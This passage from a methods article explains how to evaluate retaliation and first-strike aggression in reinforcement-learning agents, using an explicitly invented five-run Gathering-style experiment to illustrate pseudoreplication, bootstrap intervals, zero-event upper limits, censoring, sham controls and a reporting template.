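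Averaging rates across episodes can add a separate bias. Suppose an agent has three turns per episode and a 50% chance of attacking on each, and its co-player hits back immediately after every attack. For each episode, the evaluator calculates how often the agent attacked on turns that followed a hit, then averages these rates. The expected average is 5/12, or about 42%, instead of 50%. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) prove this for coin flips in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*. The bias arises because episodes with two such turns count no more than episodes with one, although they contain more of the attacks. Adding up the counts from all episodes before dividing makes the bias much smaller, and it vanishes as the number of episodes grows. The problem doesn't arise with one forced attack per episode.

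### An invented evaluation

Suppose a developer trains the same agent five times, in runs A to E that differ only in their random seeds. The game resembles Gathering, but each hit takes 5 points from its victim. The evaluator freezes the five policies and plays 200 episodes per run in each of three conditions. At a random step, an otherwise peaceful co-player walks up to the focal agent and, depending on the condition, attacks once, performs a harmless sham or does nothing. The evaluator records the next 100 steps.

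The episodes in which the co-player does nothing also serve as the never-attack test. Harm is the average number of points the co-player loses to the focal agent per 100 steps.

| Run | Never-attack episodes with a first strike | Harm after an attack | Harm after a sham | Harm with no event | Attack minus sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 200 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| B | 0 of 200 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
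| C | 6 of 200 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| D | 0 of 200 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| E | 0 of 200 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| All | 6 of 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

### The training run as the unit

First strikes occurred in 3% of run C's episodes and in none of the other four runs, so the pooled rate of 0.6% does not match the rate in any run. If all five runs had the same underlying rate, the chance of six independent strikes all falling in one run would be 5 × (1/5)⁶, or about 1 in 3,100.

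Episodes from one run share a trained policy, so they are not independent evidence about the training method. Biologists have the same problem when they take several images of one sample and analyse them as separate samples. *Analyzing nested experimental designs* calls this "pseudoreplication" and notes that different ways of handling it can give very different results from the same data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reporting results from a single training run, or seed, as "an anecdote" rather than evaluation.

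*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a formula that shows why more episodes can't replace more runs. With m training runs, K environments per run and N episodes in each environment, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(run)/m + σ²(environment)/(mK) + σ²(episode)/(mKN).

Extra episodes reduce only the last term. In the invented evaluation, treating all 1,000 episodes as independent gives the pooled rate a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. Treating the five runs' rates as five observations gives 0.6 points. Playing ten times as many episodes would hardly change that second figure.

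A hierarchical bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. The evaluator draws five runs with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then draws 200 episodes with replacement from each. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of pooled rates, and the middle 95% form the interval. Here it runs from zero to about 2.0%, while an interval that ignores which run each episode came from runs from 0.3% to 1.3%.

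Five runs are too few to take the bootstrap interval literally. About a third of the draws leave out run C, which is why the interval starts at zero even though the agents plainly do strike first sometimes. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) resamples three training runs in this way and warns that the interval is only approximate. *Position* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals often failed with few runs when comparing learning algorithms, and recommended at least 100. Most evaluators can't do that many, so they should print every run's result beside the interval.

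The right interval also depends on the question. A developer who wants to deploy run C's policy needs that policy's rate, which is 3% (95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%). A developer who plans to train the agent again needs to know how often training produces an agent like C. One run in five did (95% interval 4% to 62%). *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports intervals for the share of training runs that show a behaviour. When none of its 50 runs does, the upper limit on the chance that a new run will is 7.1%. With five runs, it would be 43%.

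A commercial language model usually has only one set of weights, so the evaluator can't sample training runs and should draw conclusions only about that model. The main units of analysis are then the scenarios and their wording. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, simulated evaluations of agents that operate phone apps. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 17% of the time when the bootstrap resampled repeated attempts alone. Resampling the app's settings as well raised this to 56%, and adding the task scenarios raised it to 95%.

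### What zero first strikes can show

Runs A, B, D and E made no first strikes in 200 episodes each, but that doesn't mean their rates are zero. If an agent's true rate is p, it gets through n independent episodes without a strike with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact upper limit on a rate when no events are observed in a medical trial. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends an approximation called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size. For 200 episodes the limit is 1.5%, so each of the four clean runs could have a true rate half as high as run C's observed 3%. The usual textbook interval is unsuitable here because its width shrinks to zero when there are no events, as D'Oro and colleagues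 point out.

The n in the formula counts independent episodes. If a deterministic policy starts from the same state 200 times, the evaluator has only one independent episode. Five clean runs of 200 episodes each would also not justify a limit of 3/1,000 for a newly trained agent, because there would still be only five runs.

An agent that strikes first in 1% of episodes has about a 13% chance of showing no first strikes in a 200-episode test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that reducing this chance below 5% takes 299 independent trials. For much rarer harms, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical, and a better test helps more than a longer one. In one of Kaur's examples, a single trial of a test that draws harm from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do for a harm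 that occurs once in a thousand.

A better test for first strikes might place the agent beside a defenceless neighbour when apples are scarce. Most acceptable agents would have to remain peaceful in this situation, because a test that provokes every agent cannot distinguish the dangerous ones.

### Time to the first strike

Run C's six first strikes came 4, 7, 9, 15, 30 and 55 steps after the co-player walked up, an average of 20. That average leaves out the 194 episodes without a strike. Statisticians treat such episodes as censored, meaning that no strike had happened when observation stopped. *PhAIL* (2026), a robot benchmark, also treats unfinished attempts as censored and never drops them.

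*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a convenient summary called restricted mean survival time. In that work it is the average number of steps, up to the end of a 20-step episode, before a language-model agent first makes a "claim" that ends its participation. For run C the equivalent figure is

(194 × 100 + 120)/200 = 97.6 peaceful steps out of 100.

If some episodes stop early, the evaluator needs a Kaplan-Meier curve. The curve starts at 1, and at each step with a strike, the evaluator multiplies it by one minus the fraction of episodes still under observation in which the agent struck at that step. Suppose a software crash had ended 40 of run C's peaceful episodes at step 20. The curve would then finish at 96.7%, compared with 96.3% if the evaluator dropped the crashed episodes and 97.0% if they counted them as peaceful to the end. The method assumes that early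 endings are unrelated to strikes. If a third agent tends to remove the focal agent when it is about to strike, the curve will make the focal agent look too peaceful.

### Retaliation, startle and deterrence

The difference between an attack and no event is 2.3 points of harm per 100 steps, but only 1.5 of these are specific to the attack. The other 0.8 also appear after the sham. Since the run is the unit, the interval for the retaliation effect comes from the five differences in the table's last column. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation 0.19, so the 95% interval is

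1.5 ± 2.78 × 0.19/√5, or about 1.3 to 1.7.

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96 because there are only five runs.

The harm after the sham changes the finding on first strikes. Suppose the logs show a first strike in 54 of the 1,000 sham episodes, with some in every run. That rate of 5.4% is nine times the pooled rate when the co-player did nothing. Runs A, B, D and E appeared free of first strikes when the co-player did nothing only because those episodes contained nothing to trigger one.

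The evaluator then tests two co-players that attack repeatedly. One stops for good once the focal agent hits it, and the other never stops. Each plays against the real policies and against copies of those policies that never retaliate.

| Co-player | Its attacks per 100 steps on the copies | Its attacks per 100 steps on the real agents | The real agents' attacks on it | Total, copies → real agents |
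|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reforms when hit | 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 8 → 4.5 |
| Never reforms | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 → 12 |

Retaliation prevents five of the first co-player's attacks per 100 steps. The effects in the five runs are 4, 5, 6, 5 and 5, which give an interval of 4.1 to 5.9. Against the second co-player, retaliation prevents no attacks and adds four.

### The verdict

These figures support a verdict along the following lines:

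> All five trained agents retaliate. One attack leads them to do 1.5 more points of harm per 100 steps than a harmless surprise does (95% interval 1.3 to 1.7). Their retaliation deters a co-player that stops when hit, but adds harm with one that does not. None is safe to place among strangers yet. All five sometimes attack a harmless neighbour that startles them, in about 5% of episodes overall. Run C also attacks neighbours that do nothing, in 3% of episodes (1.4% to 6.4%). The other four made no such attacks in 200 episodes each, but each could still make them in up to 1.5% of episodes.

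The evaluator reports no overall aggression score, because an average would hide both run C and the response to surprises. The evaluator also doesn't label run C's agent greedy or spiteful, because its motive remains unknown: the tests didn't vary the threat to the agent or its gain from attacking.

A developer could act on this by discarding run C and training the agents to tolerate harmless surprises. Retraining would produce new policies, so the evaluator would have to repeat the whole test.

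### Common errors

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Taking a retaliation rate from ordinary logs | An agent that always attacks, or ignores its co-player, also scores high |
| Averaging each episode's rate | The result changes when the evaluator adds up the counts first |
| Treating episodes as independent | The interval keeps shrinking as episodes accumulate, with no new training runs |
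| Reporting only a pooled rate | The report has no run-by-run table, or one run supplies most of the strikes |
| Reading zero strikes as proof of safety | The report says "never" and gives no upper limit |
| Dropping episodes without a strike | The average time to a first strike rests on far fewer episodes than the evaluator played |
| Comparing an attack only with no event | The report has no sham condition |
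| Counting copies as new evidence | Many episodes have identical actions and scores |
| Using poorly matched co-players | The conditions already differ before the first attack |
| Giving one verdict on deterrence | The report doesn't say which co-player the agent deterred |
| Choosing the best result afterwards | The report doesn't say how many comparisons the evaluator made |

### A reporting template

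The right-hand column uses the invented evaluation as an example, with separate rows for cause, function and justification.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| **Agents tested** | Five training runs, final policies, learning off, memory cleared between episodes |
| **Definitions** | Harm: points the co-player loses to the focal agent's hits. Provocation: a hit that the agent could see. Window: 100 steps |
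| **Norm assumed** | Hitting a neighbour that has hit nobody is wrong. Approaching it or picking free apples is allowed. The co-players had no other local rules to learn |
| **Co-players used** | Peaceful; attacks once; performs a sham; attacks until hit; attacks without stopping. All scripted, with the same appearance and movement until the first attack or sham |
| **Checks** | Share of forced shots that landed in the agent's view; movement and apples gathered before the event, by condition |
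| **Sample** | 200 episodes per run and condition; number of exclusions, with reasons |
| **First strikes** | A, B, D and E: 0 of 200 each, upper limit 1.5%. C: 6 of 200, with 97.6 peaceful steps out of 100. After a sham: 54 of 1,000 |
| **Cause** | An attack adds 1.5 points of harm per 100 steps beyond a sham. A sham adds 0.8 beyond no event |
| **Function** | Deters the co-player that reforms, adds harm with the one that doesn't. Motive unknown |
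| **Justification** | Under the norm above, attacks after a sham or no event are unjustified. Hitting back at an attacker is permitted, but a reader who requires retaliation to prevent harm would reject it against the co-player that never reforms |
| **Claims the test cannot support** | That any of these agents never strikes first; that a sixth training run would behave like these five; that run C attacks out of greed, fear or spite; that the agents would deter an attacker that learns; that they would behave the same way in groups, in other games or among strangers with other norms |
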